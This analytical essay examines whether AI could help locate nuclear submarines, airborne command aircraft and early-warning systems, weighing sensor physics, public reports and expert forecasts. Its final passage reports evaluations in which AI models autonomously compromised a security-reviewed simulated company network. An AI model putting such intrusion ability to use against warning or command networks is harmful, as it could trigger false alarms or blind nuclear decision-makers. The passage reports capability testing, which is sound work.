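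Laser light penetrates seawater more deeply than radar, but clouds block it, and on average they cover half or more of some important seas. Stefanick also calculates that a satellite would have to fire about 2,000 powerful pulses a second to hit a submarine three times while passing overhead. Any other object about ten metres across would produce a false alarm.

A steel submarine also distorts the Earth's magnetic field. This distortion falls with the cube of the distance, so a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive can detect it only ten times as far away. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that ordinary magnetic sensors work at a few hundred metres. Quantum sensors, which measure tiny changes in the states of atoms or electrical circuits, could extend this to a few kilometres, or perhaps 10 at the theoretical limit. Natural changes in the Earth's field are much larger than a submarine's signal, but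 AI might help to subtract them.

These sensors are still immature. CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* finds most quantum prototypes too fragile for combat. The developer of a magnetic sensor for the US Navy told AFCEA, a military electronics association, that the data processing worked but the sensor had not yet collected data over open water. If such sensors succeed, they will be most useful in narrow straits or for tracking a submarine that sonar has already found.

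The most exotic proposal is to detect antineutrinos, particles produced by nuclear fission in the submarine's reactor. They pass through steel, water and rock almost unaffected, so no coating or quiet machinery can hide them, but they pass through detectors almost as easily. *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (Hallsjö, 2026) calculates that a 20,000-tonne detector in the Strait of Gibraltar would register an average of 1.6 antineutrinos as a submarine passed at 18 knots. If operators raised the alarm at two, they would detect about half of such submarines, with a false alarm in about one in 180 six-hour periods.

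The signal weakens at low speed because the reactor produces less power. Under Hallsjö's main assumption, slowing to 5 knots would cut the expected count to about 0.1. Matching the Gibraltar performance across the 800-kilometre gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain would take about 133 detectors of the same size. Better software could reject more background events but could not increase the number of antineutrinos that interact.

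### Could drones cover the ocean?

An attacker could try to make up for short-range sensors by using many of them. Fetter and Sankaran assume a reliable sensor that detects submarines within 5 kilometres. With such a sensor, scanning the American patrol area once a day would take 10,000 aircraft flying continuously or 100,000 underwater drones, numbers comparable to the airliners in flight and the ships at sea, respectively, at any moment. A daily scan would still fall far short of continuous tracking, since a submarine moving at 5 knots can travel more than 200 kilometres between scans.

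Stefanick considered a relay instead, in which one drone follows a submarine until its power runs low and then calls another to take over. Nobody knows in advance where the submarine will go, so replacements would have to be waiting everywhere. If drones could signal each other over 10 kilometres, covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 of them, plus more in transit and under repair. Doubling the signalling range would cut this to about 25,000, but louder signals would be easier for the submarine to detect.

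Both estimates would change if drones became very cheap. Stefanick also expected that software able to navigate and hunt far from help would take a long time to build, the assumption that rapid progress in AI is most likely to overturn. Energy would still be a problem. In one Chinese design study, a large drone with an improved power source could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour, or for about 12 days, while a nuclear submarine can stay submerged for months.

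### Will the oceans become transparent?

Some researchers expect much more dramatic change. David Stupples, who directs electronic warfare research at City St George's, University of London, argues that AI will make the ocean transparent. His article *AI, drone ships, new sensors could leave submarines few places to hide* concludes that the submarine "will no longer move unseen". According to Asia Times, the argument is that AI could combine data from many kinds of sensor, work continuously and learn to predict where submarines will go. On this view, the oceans could be as transparent by the mid-2030s as radar made the skies in the twentieth century. A team at the Australian National University considered progress in both detection and concealment and concluded that submarines could be detectable by the 2050s, according to ANU Reporter's *Progress in detection tech could render submarines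 useless by the 2050s*.

The strongest case for transparency rests on combining sensors. A faint sound, a magnetic disturbance and a possible wake might be convincing together even if each would be worthless alone, just as using two independent sensors to find launchers produces far fewer false alarms than using one. However, the sensors have to cover the same place at about the same time. If two kinds of sensor each covered a random 1 per cent of an ocean, their coverage would overlap in only 0.01 per cent of it. Combining them should therefore work best in straits and coastal waters, where a navy can place sensors close together.

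In September 2025, a Chinese study seemed to support forecasts that submarines will become easier to find. Its central claim, reported in Chen's *AI could cut a submarine’s survival chance to 5%*, was that only one submarine in 20 might escape detection. The figure comes from simulations by a team under Meng Hao, chief engineer at a helicopter research institute, according to Army Recognition's *China Claims Artificial Intelligence Breakthrough Threatening the Stealth of US Nuclear Submarines*. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) suggests the study may be best understood as psychological warfare.

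Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI argued, according to Asia Times, that reaching 5 per cent would take several layers of connected active and passive sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on the sounds of the target submarines. China has been working on such a network for years, but published reports do not show that it has built and tested enough of it to achieve this result. The simulation may also have little bearing on searches of the open ocean, since helicopters can search only a small area at a time. Black and Kaushal still took the study seriously as a sign that China wants to keep enemy submarines out of nearby waters.

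Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission in *China's Undersea Strategy* that China was partway through arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea military power since the Cold War. China's planned surveillance network links satellites, unmanned boats, underwater gliders, seabed sensors and a data centre. The network could make parts of the western Pacific very dangerous for American attack submarines. American missile submarines have much less reason to go there, because their missiles can fly about 10,000 kilometres.

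### Why some submarines are more exposed than others

During the Cold War, the United States came close to knowing where the Soviet Union's missile submarines were. American attack submarines waited for them to leave port and followed them on patrol. David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, later told interviewers, "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Jeremiah may have remembered the operation as more successful than it was, but his account supports Long and Green's favourable view of American tracking.

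The Soviet Union could not do the same. In 1972 the CIA judged that the Soviet navy probably regarded following Western missile submarines as a "risky and unworkable scheme". American submarines were much quieter than Soviet ones, so they could follow at higher speed without being detected. Being under water is therefore not enough to keep a missile submarine safe. A noisy one followed by a quiet submarine may be easier to destroy than a well-hidden launcher on land.

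Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such a large advantage over Russia or China. In 2021 an American general said Russia's latest cruise-missile submarines were nearly as quiet as American ones, and Russia's newest missile submarines are probably only slightly noisier than those. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to hunt them with, having had 96 in its two main oceans in 1985 and 50 in total in 2022. In a war over Taiwan, it would need many of them to sink ships and protect aircraft carriers.

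Of the three countries' missile submarines, China's are probably the most exposed, although estimates of their noise conflict. In 2009 US naval intelligence rated them easier to detect than Russian attack submarines of an older design, while some Chinese sources had compared them to American attack submarines of the period. Newer versions appear to be quieter. James Fanell, a retired US naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the United States could not be highly certain of finding Chinese missile submarines once a crisis began. He proposed following every one from the moment it left port, as the Americans had done with Soviet submarines.

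The number of submarines on patrol also matters. When Britain has only one at sea, an attacker has to follow only that one, although it is very quiet and has a whole ocean to hide in. Chinese and Russian submarines can stay in protected waters, but any that head for the open ocean may have to pass foreign sensors in straits. A few extra decibels would help an attacker most in these straits, where a submarine has to come close to the sensors and a small number of arrays can cover its path.

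## Could AI help locate airborne command aircraft?

A missile submarine on patrol needs to receive orders, and the ground stations that send them are large, fixed and easy to hit. The United States and Russia therefore keep aircraft that can take over if an attack destroys command posts and transmitters on the ground.

The US Navy has 16 E-6B Mercury jets, which are modified Boeing 707 airliners. Their main job, called Take Charge and Move Out (TACAMO), is to relay the president's orders to missile submarines. NAVAIR's *E-130J popular name announced for TACAMO mission aircraft* describes this job as a vital connection for the president. Only very low radio frequencies get far into seawater, so an E-6B trails an antenna about eight kilometres long. *Navy's New 'Doomsday Plane' Delayed* (Trevithick, 2026) explains that the jets can also send orders to bombers and launch Minuteman III missiles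 from their silos by radio, a role called Looking Glass. Destroying the missiles' underground launch centres might therefore not prevent a launch.

The US Air Force has four larger E-4Bs, a military version of the Boeing 747, which serve as flying command centres but cannot launch Minuteman missiles. Russia has the Il-80, which can evacuate the president and other top officials and let them send orders from the air. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Starts Building Upgraded Doomsday Plane* (2021), the Il-80 has almost no windows outside the cockpit, to protect those aboard from a nuclear blast.

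| Aircraft | Number | Planned replacement |
|---|---|---|
| E-6B (US Navy) | 16 | 31 E-130Js for the submarine role; undecided for Looking Glass |
| E-4B (US Air Force) | 4 | E-4C, now in flight tests |
| Il-80 (Russia) | 4 in an older count | Probably the Il-96-400M |

The E-130J is a modified C-130J, a propeller-driven transport. The War Zone's *Navy ‘Doomsday Plane’ Fleet To Almost Double In Size With New E-130Js* reports that operational testing will start in June 2033 at the earliest. The US Government Accountability Office found in July 2026 that the decision to begin production had slipped by about a year. In 2025 it warned that the aircraft might be available less often than the Navy requires, so a fleet of 31 may not put twice as many aircraft in the air as the current fleet.

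The E-4C first flew on 7 August 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *E-4 National Airborne Operations Center* reports that the contract is worth $13 billion and that the old E-4B airframes are expected to last until about 2033.

Russia's plans are much less clear. In 2021 a state news agency reported that Russia was producing two Il-96-400M command aircraft, according to Defense News' *Russia is producing two new doomsday planes, says government news agency* (2021). *Russia Restarts Il-96 Program*, from the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media, describes a newly completed Il-96-400M whose purpose Russia has not disclosed. Public reports do not show that a new command aircraft has entered service.

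### How far can a radar see?

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides aircraft beyond a certain distance. If the radar is h₁ metres up and the aircraft h₂ metres up, that distance in kilometres is about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂). The formula allows for the atmosphere bending the waves slightly downwards, which adds about 15 per cent to the range.

| Aircraft's altitude | Visible to a radar on the ground | Visible to a radar at 10 km altitude |
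|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 130 km | 540 km |
| 5 km | 290 km | 700 km |
| 10 km | 410 km | 820 km |

A command aircraft over the central United States can stay more than 1,000 kilometres from any coast, out of view of radars on enemy ships and aircraft offshore. Russia has even more interior airspace. Flying lower would hide an aircraft better from surface radars but would also shorten the range of many of its radios.

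Moving the radar closer is dangerous. According to Breaking Defense's *With funding flush, Space Force hopes to speed satellites to track aircraft* (2026), General Gregory Gagnon of the US Space Force said in February 2026 that American radar aircraft would not survive just off China's coast at the start of a war. Over-the-horizon radars can detect aircraft 2,000 kilometres or more away by bouncing signals off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. But their position estimates can be wrong by many kilometres, and changes in the ionosphere interrupt their coverage.

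### Tracking aircraft from orbit

The horizon limits satellites much less. A satellite at an altitude of 500 kilometres has a line of sight to aircraft up to about 2,900 kilometres away, including those deep inside another country.

One way to use that view is moving-target radar, which can also follow lorries. Aircraft suit it better in some ways, because they fly fast enough for their echoes to stand out from the ground's and cannot stop and disappear as a launcher can. Yet Space Force officials told Breaking Defense that aircraft are harder to track, because of their speed and the clutter around them. The main difficulty is probably following an aircraft after it has been detected. A jet flying at 800 kilometres an hour can travel 67 kilometres during a five-minute gap in coverage, which leaves about 14,000 square kilometres to search, compared with 35 square kilometres for a launcher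 driving at 40 kilometres an hour.

Infrared sensors could instead look for the heat of an aircraft's engines and skin. Satellites already detect missile launches by their heat, but a jet engine is far fainter than a rocket, and thick cloud hides any aircraft beneath it. Very little public evidence shows how well satellites can follow aircraft this way.

The American programme has moved quickly. In May 2025 a US general disclosed that prototype sensors were in orbit, though officials were still waiting for data on what they could detect from there (Breaking Defense, 2025). By February 2026 the head of the Space Force, Chance Saltzman, called the data "highly encouraging". In April the Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, described the risk as low, according to Via Satellite's *Air Force Awarded Development Contract for Space-Based AMTI; Meink Says Risk Low* (2026).

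The largest contract so far went to SpaceX in May 2026. Space Systems Command's *U.S. Space Force Accelerates Fielding Space Based Airborne Target Indicator Program* announced $4.16 billion for a first constellation by 2028. Trevithick's *Pentagon’s Plans To Track Aircraft From Orbit Accelerated* (2026) notes that officials had previously spoken of the 2030s. The later $615 million round is paying Rocket Lab, STR and an unnamed company to try other kinds of sensor. By September the Space Force was preparing its first launches, according to SatNews' *U.S. Space Force Deploys On-Orbit Space Control Weapons* (2026).

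These officials were promoting a programme they wanted funded, and the test results are secret. The SpaceX announcement omits the number of satellites, their detection range and how long an aircraft might go unobserved. Given the spending, the United States will probably be able to track some large aircraft from orbit within a few years, but continuous tracking over all of Russia or China would be much harder.

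Chinese researchers have published bolder claims, with weak evidence. In 2025 they reported that a pair of radar satellites, one sending pulses and the other receiving the echoes, could detect stealth aircraft. The EurAsian Times' *China Touts “Revolutionary” Space-Borne Radar To Counter Stealth F-22 & B-21 Jets* reports that the result came from computer simulations based on the specifications of two satellites China launched in 2022. The simulated target had a small radar echo and a speed as low as 50 kilometres an hour, which made it hard to detect. A command aircraft is faster and, at the size of an airliner, would return a much stronger echo, so the method might work better against one. The researchers have not shown that it works against any real aircraft from orbit.

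Chinese reports also claim that a commercial satellite, Jilin-1, followed an American F-22 fighter through clouds in 2022. That satellite carries an optical camera, which has the usual limits of such cameras. Following one aircraft briefly is also much easier than finding it.

A third claim concerns a Chinese radar satellite 35,800 kilometres up, where it stays over roughly the same part of the Earth. The satellite tracked a moving oil tanker, and Chen reports in *3 satellites to track all* that three such satellites could watch high-value targets worldwide at any hour. But the tanker was about 340 metres long, and an aircraft is much smaller and faster. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so from that height it is more than ten million times fainter than from 600 kilometres. The radar can compensate by adding up echoes over a long period, but an aircraft would travel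 a long way in that time and its echo would smear.

In a public speech, *Remarks by CSO Gen. Chance Saltzman* (2026), Saltzman said that China is building networks in space to target American forces anywhere within seconds. That may be China's aim, but the speech is not evidence that China can already target an aircraft in flight this way.

### Recognising the right aircraft

Even if satellites could track every aircraft over a country, software would still have to identify the command post. Machine learning has done something similar with civilian data. In 2017 BuzzFeed News trained an algorithm on the flights of nearly 100 known US government surveillance planes, using features such as speed, altitude and how often they turned. The journalists applied it to about 20,000 other aircraft on a public flight-tracking website. It found surveillance planes that the public had not known about,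 but it also flagged skydiving planes, which also circle over a small area.

A command aircraft may also fly in a distinctive pattern. It has to circle tightly to make a very long antenna hang steeply, and it may stay in one area for many hours. But BuzzFeed News relied on transponders, the radios that broadcast an aircraft's identity and position, and a military crew can switch theirs off. An attacker would then need radar tracks long and unbroken enough to reveal the pattern.

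False alarms would be a smaller problem than in the search for launchers, because there are far fewer aircraft than lorries. Suppose 5,000 aircraft are over a country and one is a command aircraft. A detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would wrongly flag about five of them, whereas the same rate would produce 1,000 false alarms among a million lorries. If the government grounded civilian flights, as the United States did in September 2001, there would be even fewer false alarms. The command aircraft would then have to hide among military transports, tankers and bombers. The E-130J may be harder to pick out than its predecessor, since the US military flies many ordinary C-130s of much the same size and shape.

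Radio emissions are another possible clue. Even transmitters of the same model differ slightly, and a neural network can learn to tell them apart if it has enough recordings. *China's Space-Based Surveillance Capabilities* (Darbey, 2025) reports that China already has satellites that intercept radio signals to locate and track warships and defence systems. But a command aircraft can listen without transmitting until it has orders to pass on, and by then an attacker may be too late. No public test shows how reliably software could identify a command aircraft by its signals.

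Activity at an air base is much easier to observe. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Revealed from Space* describes how an analyst named Dahm noticed bombers, transports and radar aircraft in commercial satellite images of a Chinese fighter base. He checked other airfields and found an exercise across eight bases. Software could make such comparisons every day at hundreds of airfields, and large aircraft on open tarmac are among the objects that detectors find most reliably. Because there are only four E-4Bs, an attacker might soon notice that one was missing. The attacker would not know whether it had left or was in a hangar, or where it had gone if it had left.

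### Hitting an aircraft on the ground and in the air

One warhead would destroy a command aircraft on the ground, so the crew has to take off before it arrives. If a submarine's missile takes 14 minutes to arrive and the crew is warned and airborne nine minutes after launch, the aircraft has five minutes to get away. At an average of 500 kilometres an hour, it would be about 40 kilometres away when the warhead exploded over the runway. From 1961 to 1990 the US Air Force avoided this risk by keeping a Looking Glass command aircraft in the air at all times, which was expensive.

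A government can also spread its aircraft among more airfields. The War Zone points out that a C-130 is harder to target on the ground than an E-6B because it can use small and rough airfields that the E-6B cannot. AI could weaken this protection by quickly checking images of all those airfields, but only if the images were recent enough to show the aircraft's current location.

Even if an attacker finds a command aircraft in flight, the aircraft can move far away before a missile arrives. In the 30 minutes that a long-range missile takes, a jet can fly 400 kilometres in any direction, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 500,000 square kilometres. For a mobile launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour, the area would be about 1,250 square kilometres. Even if one warhead could bring down any aircraft within 10 kilometres, a figure invented for illustration, covering the jet's area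 would take about 1,600 warheads. Far fewer might be enough if the crew had no warning and kept circling in one place.

Even perfect tracking would not let an attacker hit the aircraft with today's ballistic missiles, because they cannot be redirected in flight. Fighters and air-defence missiles can steer towards a moving aircraft, but such missiles have ranges of a few hundred kilometres at most, so the attacker would first have to get them deep into defended airspace. A long-range missile that received updates from satellites and then homed in on the aircraft would be much more dangerous, but there is little public evidence that any country has one able to reach an aircraft thousands of kilometres inland.

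Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI might make it easier to target airborne command posts precisely, but that he expects command aircraft to remain survivable even if strike capabilities improve as much as seems plausible. Both judgments can be right, because an attacker may learn where an aircraft is and still be unable to hit it. However, Lalwani's explanation for the aircraft's safety, that the Earth's curvature limits radar, will be much weaker if tracking from orbit works. The aircraft would then depend mainly on speed, distance and timely warning to survive.

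Command aircraft also have to land eventually. Tankers can refuel them in the air, but crews tire and engines need maintenance. An attacker who had tracked an aircraft to its next airfield could strike it there. This risk would matter most in a war that lasted for days. In a disarming strike, the aircraft would need to stay in the air only long enough to pass on the order to retaliate.

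## Could AI weaken early-warning satellites and radars?

A command aircraft can escape its runway only if its crew learns in time that missiles are coming. Leaders who plan to launch on warning need the same notice. Both depend on a fairly small number of satellites and radars. An attacker already knows where nearly all of these are, so if AI weakens early warning, it will have to do so by some means other than helping to find them.

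### How two kinds of sensor confirm an attack

A ballistic missile's engines burn for only the first few minutes of flight, but their exhaust is hot enough for an infrared satellite to detect from tens of thousands of kilometres away. Different fuels and engine designs produce exhaust at different temperatures, which helps analysts identify the missile, according to The Star's *Explainer-How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024). After the engines stop, the missile is much cooler and most warning satellites can no longer detect it.

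Ground radars detect a missile later than satellites do, because the curve of the Earth hides it until it comes closer. A radar can detect a missile 1,000 kilometres up once it is within about 3,400 kilometres over the ground. If the missile travels at an average speed of 10,000 kilometres in 30 minutes, it would reach the radar about ten minutes later, whereas a satellite could give nearly 30 minutes' notice. States gain a few more minutes by putting radars near their borders or in allied countries. The radars also show how many objects are still approaching and roughly where they will land.

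The US military requires two different sources of information to confirm an incoming missile before launching a retaliatory strike, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* explains. This rule, called "dual phenomenology", relies mainly on infrared satellites and radars. It matters most for silo missiles, which an attack could destroy within half an hour, while submarines can wait until the facts are clear.

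The rule works because the two kinds of sensor tend to make different mistakes. Sunlight reflected off high cloud can look like a missile's exhaust to an infrared camera but not to a radar. An echo from the Moon once produced a false reading on an American warning radar, but it would not affect an infrared satellite. Suppose each system falsely reported an attack once a month, for ten minutes at a time, and the errors were independent. Either system alone would produce 12 false alarms a year, but their false alarms would overlap only about once in 180 years.

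Detecting a rocket with two kinds of sensor does not show what the rocket is for. In January 1995, Russia mistook a scientific rocket launched off the Norwegian coast for an American nuclear missile. The Carnegie Endowment's *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) recounts that the warning reached President Boris Yeltsin within four minutes. Yeltsin activated the "nuclear briefcase" and ordered missile forces to prepare to launch before the military worked out that the rocket was harmless. A single rocket caused alarm because Moscow feared that an American attack might open with a few missiles, perhaps only one, aimed at its command system. A second kind of sensor would have confirmed the launch, because the rocket was real.

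Requiring two confirmations also makes it easier to miss a real attack. If an attacker disabled one of the two systems, a strict rule would prevent any launch on warning. Commanders could relax the rule after losing a sensor, but they would then be relying on one system just when a false alarm would be most believable. The Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* describes US procedures for reporting outages and for switching to back-up modes after a catastrophic failure.

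A third kind of sensor detects nuclear explosions. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* lists these detectors as part of the US attack-warning system, and the United States carries them on GPS and other satellites. They could confirm that an attack was real, but only after the first warhead had exploded.

Some officials have doubted that warning could ever be good enough to base a launch on. In 1979 William Odom, an army officer on the White House national security staff, wrote that the systems were "just not good enough" to show that American missiles were under attack. He also objected that missiles launched in reply would hit "empty Soviet silos", according to the National Security Archive (2019). Sensors have improved greatly since then, but the second objection still applies because it doesn't depend on how good the sensors are.

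### The three systems in 2026

The United States keeps infrared satellites in two kinds of high orbit. In geosynchronous orbit, 35,800 kilometres up, a satellite stays over one region and can see about two fifths of the Earth's surface, but not the poles. Satellites in highly elliptical orbits fill that gap, because they are high above the northern hemisphere for most of each orbit. The US Space Force is spending nearly $15 billion on the next generation of warning satellites. According to CSIS's *Sensors and Command and Control*, some of the radars that work with the warning satellites date from the late 1970s and early 1980s, though the military has since upgraded them to track missiles for missile defence as well.

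Satellites are the weak point of Russia's early-warning system. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia relied largely on leftover Soviet hardware. According to Hendrickx's *EKS*, it announced plans for a new system in 1999 and signed a contract in 2002. The first satellite did not reach orbit until November 2015. *Early warning*, a reference page on Russia's strategic forces, lists six launches since then and four satellites that may still have been working in January 2026. Four are probably enough to watch every likely launch area continuously, but reliable detection would probably require all ten planned satellites.

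It is uncertain whether all four satellites still work. At the end of 2025 one analyst noticed that most of them had stopped making their usual orbit corrections and concluded that only one might still be working. Others replied that all four had begun drifting west at about the same time, which looked like a planned move, and that their radio signals were normal. The analyst conceded that they might be right. If only one satellite is working, Russia might learn of some launches only when its radars detect them.

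Russia has invested more successfully in radars. *Early warning* lists 15 operational radars at 11 sites. China has several large radar stations and its own infrared satellites, according to a December 2025 US Defense Department report cited by the Jamestown Foundation. Much less is publicly known about how well China's system works or what confirmation its leaders would require before launching.

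| Country | Satellites | Ground radars | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Infrared satellites in geosynchronous and highly elliptical orbits | Large radars in North America and Britain | Few satellites, each very expensive to replace |
| Russia | Perhaps four working, of ten planned | 15 listed as operational, at 11 sites | Unreliable satellite coverage |
| China | Infrared satellites, number uncertain | Several large stations | A new system with a short record |

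### What could AI add to an attack in orbit?

Large warning satellites are easy to find. They follow predictable paths, and a Russian telescope station in Tajikistan can detect objects up to 40,000 kilometres away, which is beyond geosynchronous orbit. Warning radars are buildings several storeys high that anyone can see in commercial satellite images.

AI could help more with working out what a satellite is doing. Satellites often make small corrections to their orbits, and software trained on each one's usual pattern could detect an unusual manoeuvre sooner than an analyst could. It could also combine brightness, radio activity and orbital data to assess whether a satellite is working and what it does. The dispute over Russia's satellites shows how hard this is, because experts looking at the same orbits reached opposite conclusions. More data and better software might have settled it.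 An attacker would want to know which satellites it could ignore, but such software would be just as useful to a defender for detecting an unfamiliar satellite approaching its own.

A third use is guiding a satellite as it approaches another. The satellite has to judge distance and speed and correct its own course, sometimes while out of contact with the ground. AI could make this more reliable, especially if the target moved away or many approaches had to happen at once. But Soviet spacecraft docked automatically in 1967, so modern AI would be improving an old ability. Winter-Levy raised the possibility to 80,000 Hours that AI-enhanced anti-satellite weapons could make warning satellites easier to target.

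Better software would not shorten a weapon's trip to a satellite in high orbit. The most fuel-efficient route from low orbit to geosynchronous orbit takes about five hours, ten times as long as a missile's flight between continents. Faster routes need much more fuel. An attacker that wanted to disable high satellites just before launching its missiles would therefore have to send weapons up hours earlier, or place them nearby in peacetime, where the other side could watch them. Better software also would not give the attacker more weapons, and every satellite the attacker missed could still report the launch.

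### Why an attack on warning systems is itself a warning

Operators watch early-warning satellites and radars at all hours and would notice within moments if several failed together. Leaders would not be certain that missiles were coming, but they would have strong reason to suspect it. They could send command aircraft into the air, move launchers out of their garages and order submarines to sea. The attacker would lose some of the surprise it was trying to protect, unless its missiles arrived before these orders took effect.

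The argument is weaker if the damage builds up slowly. Satellites fail on their own, solar storms disrupt them, and a state that lost one sensor a month might not recognise an attack for some time. A conventional war would also make the purpose of an attack harder to judge. Fetter and Sankaran report concern in the United States that Russia or China would attack satellites early in a conflict to hinder American conventional forces. Some of those satellites also carry nuclear communications. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a state might destroy satellites in a crisis so that its mobile launchers could move unseen. The other side could easily mistake that for the start of a nuclear attack.

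A damaged warning system also makes it harder for leaders to recognise a false alarm. In 1995 Russian sensors could track the Norwegian rocket until its path showed that it was not a threat. Without those sensors, Russia's leaders would have had to interpret an ambiguous report based on their existing fears. Disabling an enemy's warning system may therefore delay its response to a real attack, but it may also make the enemy more likely to retaliate when no attack has happened.

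The only recent sustained threat to a nuclear power's warning radars has come from Ukraine. On 23 May 2024, Ukrainian drones struck a radar station at Armavir in southern Russia and appear to have damaged both radars there. Reports three days later described a drone attack on another radar, at Orsk, but it is unclear whether the drone did any damage. *Early warning* lists the radars at both sites as operational, but public evidence does not show whether those at Armavir have returned to full service.

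Charter 97's *Giant Hole In Radar Coverage In Russia*, a commentary from a Belarusian opposition news site, goes further and says that Ukraine had disabled three strategic radars, which is probably an overstatement. Its more useful point is that the radars look for objects high above the horizon, so they could not track low-flying drones. It puts the distance of the Orsk attack at about 1,800 kilometres, so even a radar deep inside a large country may be within reach of a fairly cheap weapon. Ukraine did not need AI to find the radars because their positions were already public.

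Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, although the 2020 nuclear policy then in force allowed their use after attacks that disrupted its nuclear response. This is some evidence that damage to a warning radar does not automatically lead to nuclear war. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had no reason to think a nuclear strike would follow, and Russia still had other radars and some satellites. If the United States had damaged the same two radars during a crisis, Moscow would have found it hard to treat the damage as a local setback.

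### Would many small satellites be safer?

If a country has four warning satellites, destroying one removes a quarter of its fleet. The country could instead spread the sensors over hundreds of small satellites in low orbit. Fetter and Sankaran note that small satellites with uncooled infrared cameras have already detected rocket exhaust, and suggest that commercial communication satellites could carry similar sensors.

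A satellite 1,000 kilometres up has about 7 per cent of the Earth's surface in view, so with 100 of them, any place would have an average of about seven in view. The table shows the coverage that would be left after an attack if the surviving satellites were scattered at random.

| Satellites destroyed, of 100 | Average number in view of a given place | Share of the time with none in view |
|---|---|---|
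| 50 | 3.4 | 3% |
| 80 | 1.4 | 26% |
| 90 | 0.7 | 51% |

An attacker would have to destroy most of the constellation before large gaps appeared, and nobody could mistake the loss of 80 satellites for a series of faults. The owner could also replace them quickly. SpaceX launches about 60 communication satellites on one Falcon 9 rocket, though satellites with good infrared sensors would cost more. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that such constellations would generally strengthen nuclear deterrence.

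AI would probably help the owner of a large constellation more than its attacker. Each satellite sees a given launch for only a few minutes before it passes out of view, so software has to join many partial observations of the same missile into one track. An attacker could use AI to plan the order of its strikes, but it would still need dozens of interceptors.

One disadvantage of low orbits is that a rocket from the ground can reach them in minutes instead of hours, so an attack would give less notice. Satellites there are also more exposed to a nuclear explosion in space, which can fill low orbits with radiation that damages satellites for weeks or months. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all lost satellites after the American nuclear test Starfish Prime in 1962. One nuclear weapon might therefore disable more satellites than dozens of interceptors could.

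That danger has become more pressing. The United States warned in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. According to German media reports, German intelligence and the German military now think Russia could launch one in December 2026 (cited in Zoria, *Washington warned of a Russian nuclear satellite in 2024*, 2026). Militarnyi's *Russia Has Nuclear Satellite Ready for Launch by End of 2026* (2026) attributes a similar warning to Germany's space command. Governments have not published the evidence behind these assessments. Placing such a weapon in orbit would break the 1967 Outer Space Treaty.

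Acton (2024) argues in *Space Nukes Are Bad* that a Russian nuclear weapon in orbit would be dangerous even if Russia never used it. In a crisis, American leaders could expect to lose many satellites at any moment and feel pressure to act first. It would be sensible to keep some warning satellites in high orbits, where an explosion in low orbit would do much less harm, and to add many more in low orbit. An attacker would then have to defeat two very different kinds of constellation at the same time.

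### Keep-out zones around high satellites

In the 2021 Carnegie Endowment report, Acton, Thomas MacDonald and Pranay Vaddi proposed that China, Russia and the United States protect the high satellites by agreeing to keep their own satellites out of a zone around each other's most important warning and communication satellites. The agreement would partly be meant to prevent misunderstandings. States regularly move satellites for ordinary reasons, and a move that happened to bring one close to a warning satellite could look like preparation for an attack.

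The rules would occasionally allow a state to move a satellite through a zone if it needed to, provided it gave at least 24 hours' notice (Acton and MacDonald, 2021). The zones could not stop a determined attacker, but they would give the other side time to try to move its satellite away. Acton and MacDonald urged the three governments to begin negotiating at once, because agreement would be almost impossible to reach during a war.

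The time a zone would provide depends on its size and the intruder's speed. If the zone extended 500 kilometres from the satellite, an intruder in a circular orbit 100 kilometres lower would gain about 940 kilometres a day on its target and take roughly half a day to cross the zone. An intruder with enough fuel to approach at 100 metres a second would take less than an hour and a half. That is still longer than a missile's flight, and the approach would have revealed the operator's intentions before the intruder arrived.

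According to an article in War on the Rocks, a spherical zone suits places where an intruder can come from any direction, but the laws of motion tightly restrict how satellites move. Two satellites in the same orbit can stay fairly close together without ever colliding, so a spherical zone could exclude harmless neighbours. With the invented 500-kilometre radius, each zone would take up about 0.4 per cent of the geosynchronous ring, and 20 of them would take up about 7.5 per cent of a region that many countries and companies already use. This is a good reason to define the zones by orbit as well as distance, but the basic idea of agreeing in advance which approaches are suspicious still holds.

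AI could make such an agreement easier to enforce, because software that detects small manoeuvres would reveal violations sooner. It might also raise more false alarms about innocent manoeuvres, which is another reason to require notice.

### Could AI break into the warning network?

An attacker might be able to disable warning systems without touching a satellite or radar. Sensors send their data to command posts through computers and communication links, and an intruder in that network could in principle delay a real warning or create a false one. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to affect a command system. His reason, he told 80,000 Hours, is that undiscovered weaknesses almost certainly exist and AI might be very good at finding them. He thought a cyberattack might be most useful for buying time for the rest of a disarming strike.

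AI has become much better at this kind of work since that interview. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had gone through a security review, and the testers had not deliberately planted any way to break in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

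*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Eight months earlier, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported the first success by any model against a small and weakly defended network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience. Experts who based their estimates of the cyber risk to nuclear systems on the AI of 2025 should now raise those estimates.

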